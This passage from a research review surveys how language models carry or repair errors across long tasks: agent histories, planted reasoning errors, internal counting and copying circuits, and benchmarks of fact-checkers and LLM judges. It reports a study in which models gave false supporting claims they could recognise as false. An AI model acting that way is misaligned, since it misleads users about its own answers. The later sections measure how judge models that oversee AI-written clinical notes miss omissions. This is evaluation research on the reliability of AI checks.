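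Correcting an error in an agent's history can make later work worse if the error also exists outside the text. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped AI agents after they had entered a wrong value in a plan, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The new model got 66% of upcoming entries right when a note pointed out the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note had no useful content. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value lowered this share from 50% to 44%, probably because the new model had no reason to fix an entry that looked right.

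This limits how far the rewritten histories of Sinha and colleagues can guide practice. In their task the running total exists only in the conversation, so correcting the text also corrects the value. An agent's wrong entry stays in the plan even after every mention of it is removed from the text, and later steps that depend on it can still go wrong.

### Agents and newer models

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs on three agent benchmarks: GAIA (questions for general assistants), ALFWorld (household chores simulated in text) and WebShop (simulated online shopping). They read other researchers' annotations and looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop resemble self-conditioning. One WebShop agent, for example, kept rewording its search and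 paging through irrelevant results. Such an agent may be copying its own earlier behaviour, or it may not know a better search. We can't tell which from the percentages, because the runs weren't compared with runs whose history had been rewritten. Sinha and colleagues also accept that judging steps on these tasks is subjective.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) gives more direct evidence of copying. Small models acting as agents tended to repeat a tool call that had just failed. A second failure of the same call strengthened the effect by 3.33 nats, multiplying the probability of another repeat by about 28. Rewording the error message made almost no difference, but replacing the exact text of the failed call with a description of the failure stopped the exact repeats in every model tested. So the models seem to have been copying the text of the call, which fits the idea that conditioning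 is a by-product of pattern continuation.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then asked the same question again. Performance fell by 38% on problems about shapes and by 40% on coding problems. It dropped by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, so a little reasoning may not protect a model from planted errors.

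These results are weaker evidence about repetitive tasks than they seem. The planted mistake was an answer to the same question the model had to answer next, so the model could fail just by repeating it. In a list of sub-tasks, an earlier mistake belongs to a different item, so copying it would usually make no sense. The coding experiments also used problems that the model had failed on its first attempt.

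### Errors inside one answer

Sinha and colleagues planted errors in earlier turns of a conversation, where a user message separates each answer from the next. This is an important limit for repetitive tasks, because a model that multiplies two long numbers or checks a report usually writes all its steps in one continuous answer.

A direct test of conditioning within one answer would use parallel sub-tasks. For example, researchers could plant wrong verdicts for the first ten sentences of a summary and measure how well the model checks the next ten. Since no verdict depends on another, any loss of accuracy would come from conditioning. The experiments below instead plant an error in a chain of dependent steps and score the final answer, so they measure how often a model carries the error forward or repairs it.

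*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early work on errors within an answer. The researchers wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then explained with a false claim. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 87%, so the models made false claims that they could recognise as false, apparently to support an answer they had already given. The researchers called this hallucination snowballing. Some dependence between the errors is expected, since an explanation of a wrong answer almost has to contain something false, but the models could also have used the explanation to correct the answer.

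Other experiments plant errors in the model's working. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted an error, such as a moved decimal point, and the first model continued as if it had written the error itself. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K school word problems that each model solved.

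| Model | No planted error | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

Some repairs were explicit. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, and the planted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated an overtime rate of $15, then wrote that the multiplier in the problem was 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12. The model could find this mistake by rereading the question, but it would have to redo the multiplication to notice a wrong product such as 47 × 95 = 4,365.

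Newer models are less affected by planted errors. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted mathematical errors in intermediate steps and found that accuracy fell by 56% for Gemma 3 4B but only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for Qwen3-235B.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models with seven kinds of disruption, including wrong steps and invented mathematical facts. Most models recovered almost every time. EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B stayed above 99% even after the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with room to reason after each. Recovery depended on the model that continued the text more than on the text itself. When QwQ-32B took over from the weakest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, it succeeded on 97% of problems, while the weak model succeeded on only 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's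 work.

After a disruption, the models wrote more sentences expressing doubt, such as "wait, that's not right". When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning so far, such sentences became rarer and accuracy dropped, although the content was the same. Adding "Wait" after a disruption helped a little in most cases. Expressing doubt therefore seems to help models recover, but recovery takes extra text. After a wrong step, most of the models wrote 9% to 32% more text than they had originally.

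The recovery rates are high partly because von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models could solve. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a mistaken first step was harder to recover from on complex problems, and that reasoning models' ability to correct themselves appears overstated. Von Recum and colleagues also report that models in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) struggled to recover from an unhelpful thought placed at the very start of their reasoning.

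In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed a number in one step of a model's written solution, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The models carried the error through to a wrong answer far more often on harder problems. Gemma-2-9B did so in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in about 12% and 78%. On the easy problems, Gemma usually reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so it apparently didn't need the written step. Repetitive arithmetic resembles the harder set, because the model can't hold all the results in one pass and has to rely on what it has written.

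The size of the planted error hardly mattered, as adding 1 to a number did about as much damage as doubling it and adding 3. Early errors did more harm than late ones. Across all the kinds of error and task that Jia and Mu tested on Gemma, 33.5% of errors planted a quarter of the way through the chain led to a wrong answer, compared with 22.5% of those planted three quarters of the way through.

The GSM8K results conflict with those of Silver and colleagues, who found that the larger Gemma 2 27B rarely recovered. Silver and colleagues planted every error in the first 100 tokens, often in a quantity that the rest of the solution needed. Jia and Mu changed numbers at three points in the chain, some of which may not have mattered later, and tested only problems the model had already solved. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but it is large enough to be a reason to distrust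 any single recovery rate.

The format of the working can also distort such tests. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave models correct working that ended in a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, while Qwen 2.5 32B did so in about 1%. A small model may therefore fail a corruption test because it copies the last number it sees, regardless of the steps.

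### Planted errors and natural ones

A model may recover from a planted error more easily than from one of its own. Whatever led it to make a mistake may also stop it from noticing the mistake, while an inserted error can look out of place. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models corrected errors more often when the errors came from outside than when they were in the model's own output. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which examined mistakes that models made unprompted, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary ones on tasks that reward step-by-step computation. But on a set of visual puzzles, they still recovered from only 23% of detected failures, far below the rates for planted errors in von Recum and colleagues' study. Some of that gap must come from the difficulty of the puzzles.

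The only measurement of something like conditioning within one answer also comes from natural errors. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied models that tracked a changing arrangement of items in one long piece of reasoning, and found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely. Conditioning would cause this, but so would uneven difficulty in the task, because a hard stretch would produce several errors in a row. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a pattern closer to dependence on earlier errors, in which a small reasoning model working on competition maths often made errors early that then spread through steps consistent with one another.

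The difference between planted and natural errors also matters for training. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. The training brought no significant improvement, even on simple tasks, and models that caught their own errors often repeated them in the correction. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the inserted errors and those models make themselves.

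Nam and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer. Planting mistakes in the training conversations improved performance in error-filled contexts by 43% to 60% compared with the same training without them. The models were small, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and learned to ignore a wrong answer to the question they were currently answering. No one has tested whether the same training would keep a model accurate on the fiftieth sentence of a report after mistakes on the tenth and twentieth.

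## Studies of the network's internals

The experiments described so far measure a model's output. Hou and colleagues fitted a formula to accuracy scores with their spin model. Interpretability researchers go further by looking inside the network to find where an item gets lost.

A transformer keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for every token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads add information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then a block called an MLP updates each vector separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector in the final layer, so anything it uses from the prompt has to reach that vector.

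Some researchers only observe the network's internal vectors, often with a probe, a simple formula trained to calculate a quantity such as a count from them. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Other researchers delete or change part of the network and check whether the answer changes, which is better evidence of a cause.

### The products behind each digit

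A model that multiplies without writing out intermediate steps has to gather the right digit products for each digit of the answer. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) studies how this works in small models with two layers and four attention heads per layer, trained from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers. The models write the answer from right to left.

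For 4738 × 6295, each digit of the answer needs the digit products in its own column and the carry from the column before.

| Answer digit, from the right | Products in its column | Total with carry | Digit written | Products needed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8×5 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 2nd | 8×9 + 3×5 | 91 | 1 | 3 |
| 3rd | 8×2 + 3×9 + 7×5 | 87 | 7 | 6 |
| 4th | 8×6 + 3×2 + 7×9 + 4×5 | 145 | 5 | 10 |
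| 5th | 3×6 + 7×2 + 4×9 | 82 | 2 | 13 |
| 6th | 7×6 + 4×2 | 58 | 8 | 15 |
| 7th | 4×6 | 29 | 9 | 16 |
| 8th | none | 2 | 2 | 16 |

The fourth digit depends on ten of the 16 products, six of them only through the carry. The total with the carry (145 for the fourth digit) contains everything the model needs from earlier columns.

Bai and colleagues trained one model to multiply using only questions and answers. It got 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole products, and a model with 12 layers did no better. They trained another with implicit chain-of-thought, in which the training examples start with full written working and lose a few tokens each round until only the question and answer remain. This model got every product right without writing any working.

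In the successful model's first layer, each head attends to one pair of digits at a time, such as 3 and 9, and stores the pair in the current token's vector. In the second layer, heads collect the stored pairs needed for the next digit. For the third digit of this example, two second-layer heads attend to six earlier tokens. The vector of the last digit of 6295 holds the pair 7 and 5, and the vector of the 2 holds 3 and 9 as well as 8 and 2. The vector of the first answer digit holds the two pairs from the previous column. The heads store each pair as a weighted sum of the two digits' vectors, so the network still has to compute the product.

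Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a question and measured the effect on each answer digit. In the model trained only on answers, some of the question digits that determine the middle answer digits had no effect on them. A probe could also calculate the column totals much more accurately from the successful model's vectors than from this model's.

The model trained only on answers quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the other four, although all the remaining error came from them. Bai and colleagues conclude that training got stuck in a local optimum, a state that no small change to the weights improves. This is plausible because a model with nine of the ten products for a digit still usually gets that digit wrong, so learning the products one at a time improves its answers little.

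The researchers tested the explanation by changing the training. A two-layer model that also had to predict the column totals reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written working. This is good evidence that the missing products caused the failure, though the researchers didn't delete attention heads from the finished models to see which products disappeared. The models were also tiny, so the result doesn't establish how a production model multiplies.

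Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication does not need information from distant digits. Wei put the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network multiplied 4,096-bit numbers correctly in every test. Transformers given the same grid learned the single update but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

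Wei's result shows that the layout creates the distance, but it doesn't undermine the explanation of why transformers fail on a line of text. The grid also already contains every digit product, so the network can't leave one out and only has to add them up.

### Runs of identical tokens

A network can lose information about how many items it has read when the items are identical. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5, then a leading production model, for the last element of a string of ones ending in a single zero. It began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 elements. It did considerably better when the zero came first and it was asked for the first element.

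Barbero and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If a head attends equally to 300 ones and a zero, the average is 0.99668, and with 301 ones it is 0.99669. Language models often use number formats that keep only two or three significant digits, which would round both averages to the same value. The researchers prove that if two sequences differ only because one repeats the last token once more, their final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. The proof assumes that information about position fades with distance. They also measured the effect inside Gemma 7B, an open model, without intervening on its internals.

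*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that rounding can prevent a model from stopping at the right point. A computer that keeps three significant digits and repeatedly adds 1 gets stuck at 1,000, because 1,001 rounds back to 1,000. In the models the proof covers, attention sums get stuck in the same way, so after a long enough run of one token, another copy doesn't change the next prediction. A model that must copy such a run therefore either makes a mistake before the end or never stops. Making the network wider doesn't prevent this.

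The proof covers only models that encode position as a bias on attention that stops changing beyond some distance. Most leading models use RoPE, which encodes position by rotating the vectors that attention compares. Frontier models fail in similar ways. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters, and on other strings of 300 identical characters it stopped early or returned nothing. Guo and colleagues saw only the outputs of these models, so the cause of these failures is a conjecture.

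They also trained small models to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that limit, six-layer RoPE models copied 97% of random strings correctly but only 26% of strings made of one letter, with large differences between training runs. A two-layer model that recorded each position's remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13 copied both kinds perfectly. The combination of remainders repeats every 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 positions, and the model's accuracy on random strings collapsed just past that length, so it almost certainly used the remainders to find its place.

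Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, intervened in a full-sized model, Llama 2. Language models normally give the first token of a text far more attention than the rest. In Llama 2, the first attention layer marks that token, and a neuron in a later layer then greatly enlarges its vector. But the first layer can't distinguish a long run of identical tokens from a single first token, because the average of many identical vectors equals any one of them, so it marks the repeated tokens too. The model then gives them so much attention that it drifts into unrelated text. Deleting the neuron reduced the enlarged vectors, and a correction based on this largely fixed the drift. Yona and colleagues found similar patterns in other Llama models and in Mistral.

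The items in a repetitive task are rarely identical, but the answers may be. A model that checks 100 sentences may write "true" 90 times, and its previous answers are then little help in working out which sentence comes next. No study covered here tests this directly.

### Counts that never reach the answer

On shorter lists, the network often has the right count internally but still gives the wrong answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small open models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples. Three of them always gave the same wrong number, such as 14 for the Llama model with three billion parameters. Probes could calculate the right count from the vectors in nearly every layer, and the models did not concentrate their attention on a few apples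 any more than they did in other lists.

Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to MLP blocks, usually 85% to 93% of the way through the network. In the three-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing the block's output with its average on lists of different words brought the answer to within one of the true count at all six lengths tested. In the one-billion-parameter model, deleting the block changed some answers from 8 to 16 but never corrected one. The block therefore affects the answer but isn't the whole cause.

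The probes may overstate how well the models count. Each extra apple makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt's length. The tests also used very few prompts.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven larger open chat models on 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could still calculate the true count 85% to 96% of the time. The models also failed in different ways. Qwen 2.5 32B often gave an even number for an odd-length list, and in one comparison it got every list of ten right but only 5% of lists of eleven. Llama 3.1 70B usually undercounted.

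Ait Hou and colleagues then reversed and halved the output of a late MLP block. This corrected about 20% of Qwen 2.5 32B's errors on odd-length lists but only 5.5% of Gemma 2 27B's, although Gemma makes the same kind of error. In Qwen, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 others wrong. On this evidence, a general fix for miscounting looks unlikely.

A count that can be read from a model's internals also isn't necessarily the one the model uses. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found a running count at every depth of six open models. When the researchers shifted that count at every item in the list, the answer changed in only three of the models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for every 1 the count was shifted.

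These results are consistent with those of Barbero and colleagues, who saw failures begin at hundreds of tokens. A network may represent a count of 11 clearly but fail to distinguish 300 from 301.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, keeps an internal count of the characters in a line of text and uses it to decide where to break the line. They confirmed this by intervening on the count. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a small group of components that tracks the remaining length of a text. This group serves several tasks and appears in more than one model, and its geometry largely matches that of Claude's counter.

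*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) suggests that a model's internal counters matter most at unfamiliar lengths. Deleting the character count from one layer of a model had little effect on line breaks at familiar widths, but errors grew as the lines got wider. However, a character count doesn't record which items the model has already handled.

### Finding the place to copy from

To work through a list, a model has to return to the right item in the prompt at each step. The best-understood mechanism for this is the induction head, an attention head that continues a sequence seen earlier. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces it on the text "a b c a b". In an early layer, a head adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector of "c" records that "b" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "b" looks for a token that followed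 an earlier "b", finds "c" and copies it to the output.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that deleting induction heads from small models without MLP blocks harms their ability to learn from examples in the prompt, and that the mechanism is more complex in larger models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that larger open models, including Llama-2-7b, paraphrased text they should have copied when 32 induction heads were disabled.

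Induction heads work well if every context is unique. According to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), a model needs only an induction head to copy a list in which every token is different, and models trained on such lists could also copy longer ones. But suppose a model must copy "red, blue, green, red, blue, yellow". After it first writes "red, blue", it could continue from either of two places in the prompt. If it picks the later one, it writes "yellow" and skips three items. If it picks the earlier one after the second "red, blue", it writes "green, red, blue" again and faces the same choice, so it may start to loop.

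In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) looked for copying errors in pretrained Llama and Qwen models. The models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly but made errors on 500-token paragraphs of meaningless Latin-style text. As the induction account predicts, the errors began mainly at tokens that were followed by different tokens at different points in the paragraph. Some errors became long insertions from which the model never recovered. Because this evidence comes from the models' outputs, it is consistent with the induction account but does not prove it.

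A model could avoid the ambiguity by tracking position, for example by fetching the 40th token of the source when it writes the 40th token of the copy. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that this is awkward for a transformer because standard position encodings make it easy to look back a fixed distance, but the distance from a copied token to its original grows with the length of the text. They conjecture that models mix matching by context with matching by position.

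One study found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro copied strings less accurately when the strings contained more exact repetition. Its internal evidence comes from a two-layer model trained for the study. When that model miscopied a 100-token string, its final attention head attended to the correct token but also, at regular intervals, to wrong tokens nearby. The study did not include an intervention on that head, and its extension of the finding to the frontier models is conjecture.

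Wen and colleagues also changed how models encode position. They gave each token a row and a column, so that an original token and its copy on the next line share a column. A one-layer model with this encoding copied strings more than 1,000 times longer than those it was trained on. The column number makes each place in the list distinct, roughly as written item numbers might in an answer.

The cause of endless loops is less settled. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two competing explanations: repetition in the training text and copying circuits in the trained network. The two may be connected, because repeated training data damages induction heads. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports evidence for two separate mechanisms. In one, induction heads outweigh the other heads in determining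 the output. In the other, which appears early in training, attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. This can keep a loop going even if the prompt contains no repetition.

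## Tests on long documents

A model that loses its place while copying a list can presumably also lose it while checking a document for contradictions. Copying errors are visible in the copy, but a verdict of "no contradiction" doesn't show whether the model skipped a sentence. The earliest evidence about documents therefore comes from the pattern of wrong verdicts.

### Two fact-checking tests from 2024

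Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long out of date, on two sets of texts. HaluEval contains summaries, some with false statements written by ChatGPT, and the task is to detect whether a summary contradicts its source. SciFact pairs scientific claims with abstracts of research papers. Each claim is a single sentence, so the researchers had GPT-4 expand it into an article and asked the models whether the article contradicted the abstract.

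Recall is the share of false texts that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are in fact false. GPT-4 scored as follows, in percent.

| Method | HaluEval precision | HaluEval recall | SciFact precision | SciFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 93.4 | 48.8 | 94.4 | 54.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning in one answer | 90.1 | 58.7 | 94.2 | 61.0 |
| A separate check of each sentence | 85.4 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 86.1 |

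When GPT-4 answered directly, the texts it flagged as false were nearly always false, but it missed about half of the false texts. Skipped sentences would produce this pattern, because skipping a text's one false sentence lowers recall but skipping true sentences doesn't lower precision. Checking each sentence separately prevents most skips, and recall rose on both sets with this method.

But a model that reads every sentence and flags only obvious contradictions would get the same scores. In the Germanwings example, the model did address the false claim about the video but judged it wrongly.

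### Why separate checks raise recall anyway

The rise in recall may have a less interesting explanation. After checking the sentences, the model answers whether any of them contradicts the source, so flagging one sentence is enough to flag the whole text. If a model wrongly flags 3% of true sentences, and these mistakes are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26% of ten-sentence texts in which every sentence is true.

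Wrongly flagging true sentences also raises recall. Suppose a model catches a false sentence half the time and wrongly flags 3% of true ones. If a ten-sentence text contains one false sentence, the chance that the model flags the text is 1 − 0.5 × 0.97⁹ = 62% rather than 50%, because flagging any of the nine true sentences also counts as a success.

The prompt's wording probably added to this. For each sentence, the model had to choose between "totally aligned with the document for sure" and a contradiction. A sentence that the source only partly supports, or doesn't address, fits neither option, and a cautious model would label it a contradiction.

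The HaluEval scores allow a rough test of this explanation. Zhang and colleagues also report accuracy, and their figures are consistent if half of the summaries are false. In that case, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 3.4% of sound summaries when it answered directly and 12.0% when it checked sentences separately. The signal-detection measure d′ describes how well a judge separates two groups, regardless of how readily it flags things. It assumes that the judge's evidence follows bell curves of equal width in the two groups, and it is the distance between those curves in standard deviations. For GPT-4, d′ is about 1.8 with direct answers and 1.7 with separate checks. So the separate checks made GPT-4 flag more summaries without making it better at telling false ones from sound ones.

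GPT-3.5's d′ did rise, from about 0.6 with direct answers to 1.4 with separate checks. Step-by-step reasoning in a single answer also gave 1.4, with far fewer correct and false flags. The bell-curve assumption behind d′ is crude, so small differences mean little, but on this evidence the gain in recall comes mostly from the model flagging texts more readily.

Results on SciFact are similar. The published percentages match whole numbers out of 187 false articles. With direct answers, GPT-4 flagged 102 of these and 6 sound articles. With separate checks, it flagged 161 false articles and 49 sound ones, which is 59 more false articles caught and 43 more false alarms. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if false texts are common. If only one summary in 20 were false, precision at the HaluEval rates would be 43% for direct answers and 23% for separate checks.

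Verdicts on individual sentences would help to settle the question, but the published scores cover only whole texts.

### How much of a document a checker covers

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring coverage in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*. They tested 95 models on 87 tasks that use real clinical text, such as extracting every medical event from a patient's record. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 models. The strongest models lost little (1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash), and weaker ones lost much more.

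They also measured the share of medical concepts in the input that appeared in the model's reasoning. When the reasoning covered more of them, answers were more accurate and reasoning reduced accuracy less. This would be expected if models skip parts of a record while writing out their steps, but some records may also be harder both to cover and to interpret.

*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write expert reports, has a model go through each report sentence by sentence, extract the claims and look up outside documents where needed. This procedure covers about 91% of the claims that can be verified, so a single false claim placed at random among them would have about a 9% chance of going unchecked.

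A checker that works from a list also misses what the list omits. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether models notice that an answer cites an outdated document. They used the index of RFCs, technical documents that define how the internet works and are often replaced by newer ones. With a correct record of the replacements, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted the links for 24 replacements from the record.

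| Model | Caught with the incomplete record | Caught from the document texts alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could find almost all of these faults by reading, but with the record in the prompt they missed most of them, usually without reporting any problem. They apparently treated documents with missing links as still in force. The sample is small, but the result recurred when the researchers removed a different set of links.

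### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether models notice gaps. It uses poems, sequences of numbers and proposed code changes from GitHub. It removes about a tenth of the lines from each document, gives the model the original and the shortened version together, and asks it to list the missing lines. For the poems, the prompt describes a student reciting from memory who might have missed some lines. The benchmark has 4,302 tests averaging 5,000 tokens, and a short ordinary program could solve all of them.

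The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A model that copied the whole original would have a recall of 100% but a precision of about 10%, giving an F1 of about 18%.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
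| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |

Reasoning raised the average score by 7.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini's reasoning was on average 5.7 times as long as the original document. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were rewriting the document to find the gaps.

Length alone can't explain the low scores. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter books instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested found nearly all of them in poems, with an F1 of about 99.5%, and scored at least 86.2% on code. This comparison is somewhat uneven, because a line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem even without the original, whereas a poem with a line missing may still read well. Inserting other lines by the same poet would be a fairer test.

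Fu and colleagues propose that attention is the cause. Attention finds relevant earlier tokens by comparing each token's query with their keys, but a deleted line has no tokens in the shortened version and therefore no keys to match. To test this, they put the marker "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores also helped, but less.

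The attention hypothesis fits these results, but the markers don't prove it. A marker also shows how many lines are missing and where, so the model no longer has to compare the two versions, which would make the task easier for a person too. Even without a marker, a deletion leaves some trace, because the line after the gap follows a different line than it did in the original. A network could in principle detect that mismatch from the tokens that remain. In many of the number sequences the trace is obvious, such as a jump from 117 to 125 in a list that otherwise rises by 4, and the best models did very well on numbers. Nobody has looked inside a model during this task to see where the comparison fails.

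Models also scored worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a higher deletion rate produces longer runs of missing lines, which a model can copy out without interruption. A simpler explanation is that F1 falls when there is less to find, even if the model's error rates stay the same. For example, a model that finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly lists 2% of the lines that are present has an F1 of 88% if half of the lines are missing and 81% if a tenth are.

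Newer scores are scarce. The AbsenceBench site, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash first. In May 2026, *Croissant Tasks*, which proposes a standard format for describing evaluations so that others can rerun them, repeated the test with Claude 4 Sonnet on 3,278 documents. A leaderboard, Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, lists scores that appear to come from this rerun, although it labels the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code changes, it scored 44.7% with one version of the test set-up and 23.4% with the other.

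If those scores belong to Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model had already nearly solved two of the three parts. Code changes remain hard, and a 21-point gap between two set-ups suggests that the prompt matters as much as the model. Wizwand also gives an exact-match score of 63.3% for the better set-up. This is presumably the share of documents for which the model listed exactly the right lines. If so, more than a third of its answers contained a mistake.

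A model with a perfect score on the benchmark could still fail to notice missing information in ordinary work, where nobody supplies the complete original. For example, when a report leaves out a relevant study, there is no full version to compare it with.

### Reviewers of answer lists

In August 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues tested this harder situation in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They asked models to review lists of English words that share a given meaning and suggest words to remove or add. The correct lists came from WordNet, a dictionary database. The researchers added two wrong words to some lists and deleted two correct words from others.

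| Reviewer | Wrong additions caught | Omissions restored | Needless additions per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.86 | 0.15 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.86 | 0.38 | 5.46 |

The largest model restored more of the missing words, but mostly because it added words to every list, including more than five to each list that was already correct. Some of those additions may be real synonyms that WordNet lacks, in which case the last column overstates the errors.

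A reviewer can check each word on the list by asking whether it belongs there, but it can check a missing word only if it thinks of that word first. According to Chen and colleagues, even a reviewer with perfect judgement of individual words can't certify that a list is complete unless it tries every possible word or knows how many words there should be. This limit also applies to people.

It doesn't apply to the second experiment, in which the reviewer saw all 15 candidate words and a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter". GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the wrong additions and restored 64% of the omissions, but it also proposed removals on 64% of the lists that were already correct and additions on 54% of them. Its success rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 30 percentage points for wrong additions and by only 9 for omissions, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance.

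Every missing word in that experiment was in the prompt, so GPT-5.1 could have found it by testing 15 words one at a time. Reasoning might help it do this. When GPT-5.1 had to write such lists itself, its F1 was 67% without reasoning and 98% with a small amount of it.

### Judges of clinical notes

AI scribes turn the transcript of a medical consultation into a note for the patient's record, and companies often have a second model, a judge, compare the note with the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured what such judges miss. They listed the facts established in each consultation, produced a clean note, and then made copies that each omitted, added or altered one fact. Their main test has 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered fact and 112 clean ones.

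The tests covered eight versions of the judge, which differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it was asked once or eight times. When the judges scored both a flawed note and its clean version, they ranked the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time if it had an added or altered fact, and 50% to 63% of the time if it had an omission. These figures count ties as half, so chance would be 50%.

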